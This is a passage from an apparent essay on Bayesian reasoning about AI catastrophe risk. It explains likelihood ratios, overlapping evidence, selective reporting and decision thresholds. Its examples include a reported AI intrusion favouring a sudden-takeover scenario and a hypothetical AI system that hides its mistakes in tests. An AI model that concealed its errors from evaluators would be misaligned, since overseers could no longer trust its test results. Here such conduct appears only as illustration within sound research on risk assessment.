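Two people who both start with a p(doom) of 10% would move to 17% and 7%. Reporting a likelihood ratio was supposed to let the audience use their own priors, but anyone who calculates one for catastrophe as a whole has to use part of her own. Although her total probability of catastrophe cancels out, the ratio still depends on how she divides that probability among the scenarios.

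Lund and Iyer give the general formula:

likelihood ratio = Σ wᵢ P(E | catastrophe scenario i) / Σ vⱼ P(E | safe scenario j)

The weights w and v each add up to 1. They don't affect the likelihood ratio if the evidence is equally probable in every catastrophe scenario and equally probable in every safe one. That may hold for simple forensic comparisons, but it hardly holds for AI. "No catastrophe" also covers different scenarios, including futures in which AI stops improving and futures in which very powerful AI works well.

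A better report would give each scenario its own ratio. Compared with no catastrophe, the intrusion favours a sudden takeover by 2 to 1 and counts against a gradual loss of control by 2 to 1. A reader who gives each scenario a prior of 5% can calculate that her p(doom) should rise from 10% to about 12%. This works only if she has a prior for every scenario and the scenarios are specific enough that each one roughly determines the probability of the evidence.

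### Evidence that overlaps

Weights of evidence can be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. METR and Redwood Research both published the report on the July intrusion. Someone who starts at 10% and gives the report a likelihood ratio of 4 should move to 31%. If they counted each copy separately, they would get a ratio of 16 and move to 64%. Reports by different investigators can also overlap, because they may rely on the same records. The ratio for a later report should compare how probable it is on each hypothesis given what the earlier reports have established, so the second copy of the July report has a ratio of 1.

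Dependence can also make evidence stronger than it looks. Suppose someone divides her probability of catastrophe equally between the two scenarios above. An intrusion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and it raises sudden takeover's share of that probability from 50% to 80%. Because of this shift, a second, similar intrusion has a ratio of 1.7. The two together have a ratio of about 2.1, more than the 1.6 she would get by multiplying 1.25 by itself. The combined ratio is higher even if the intrusions are independent within each scenario. Good noted that adding weights of evidence usually requires hypotheses that are not composite.

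Readers may also have already counted the evidence. Someone who gave a p(doom) of 10% in October 2026 had probably heard about the July intrusion. If she reads that the intrusion's likelihood ratio is 3 and moves to 25%, she has counted it twice. She needs to apply the ratio to the probability she would have given without knowing about the intrusion, which may be hard to reconstruct.

### Evidence that someone has selected

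Suppose an AI system hides its mistakes in 30% of tests if it is dangerous and in 10% if it is safe. Each test in which it hides a mistake then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of danger. If an activist publishes only three of these tests, the evidence seems to favour danger by 27 to 1. But if the company ran 20 tests and the system was honest in the other 17, the whole record has a ratio of 27 × (0.7/0.9)¹⁷, or about 0.38, which favours safety. A company that published only the 17 honest results would mislead people in the opposite direction.

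Turing noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. Evidence can therefore favour a false hypothesis by 20 to 1 or more at most one time in 20. This is reassuring about a single test chosen in advance, but someone who looks through 100 independent indicators may find as many as five this misleading, and could publish only those.

ENFSI's rule that experts should estimate the probabilities before they see the results partly addresses this problem. AI researchers could do the same by announcing in advance which tests they will run and how much weight they would give each result. When an event is unplanned, outsiders have to ask what investigators left out. METR notes in its report that OpenAI removed no information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

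### What to do with a ratio

When Good presented his work on weight of evidence, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked, "What shall I do with weight of evidence?" Good answered that one should add it to the initial log odds, then combine the final odds with utilities to make a decision.

In the earlier launch example, the company should launch its AI system only if the probability of danger is below 1/6. Suppose three managers with different priors agree that a test result favours danger by a likelihood ratio of 4. The result changes the decision only for the manager whose prior was 10%, who would have launched before the test but now gives danger a probability of 30.8% and should not. A manager whose prior was 1% moves to 3.9% and should still launch, while one who started at 50% should not launch with or without the test.

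A government adviser who reports only a likelihood ratio leaves the minister to supply the prior, although he may have spent far less time on the subject than she has. She could also report her own prior and posterior, labelled as hers. The minister could then use her prior unless he had a reason to replace it.
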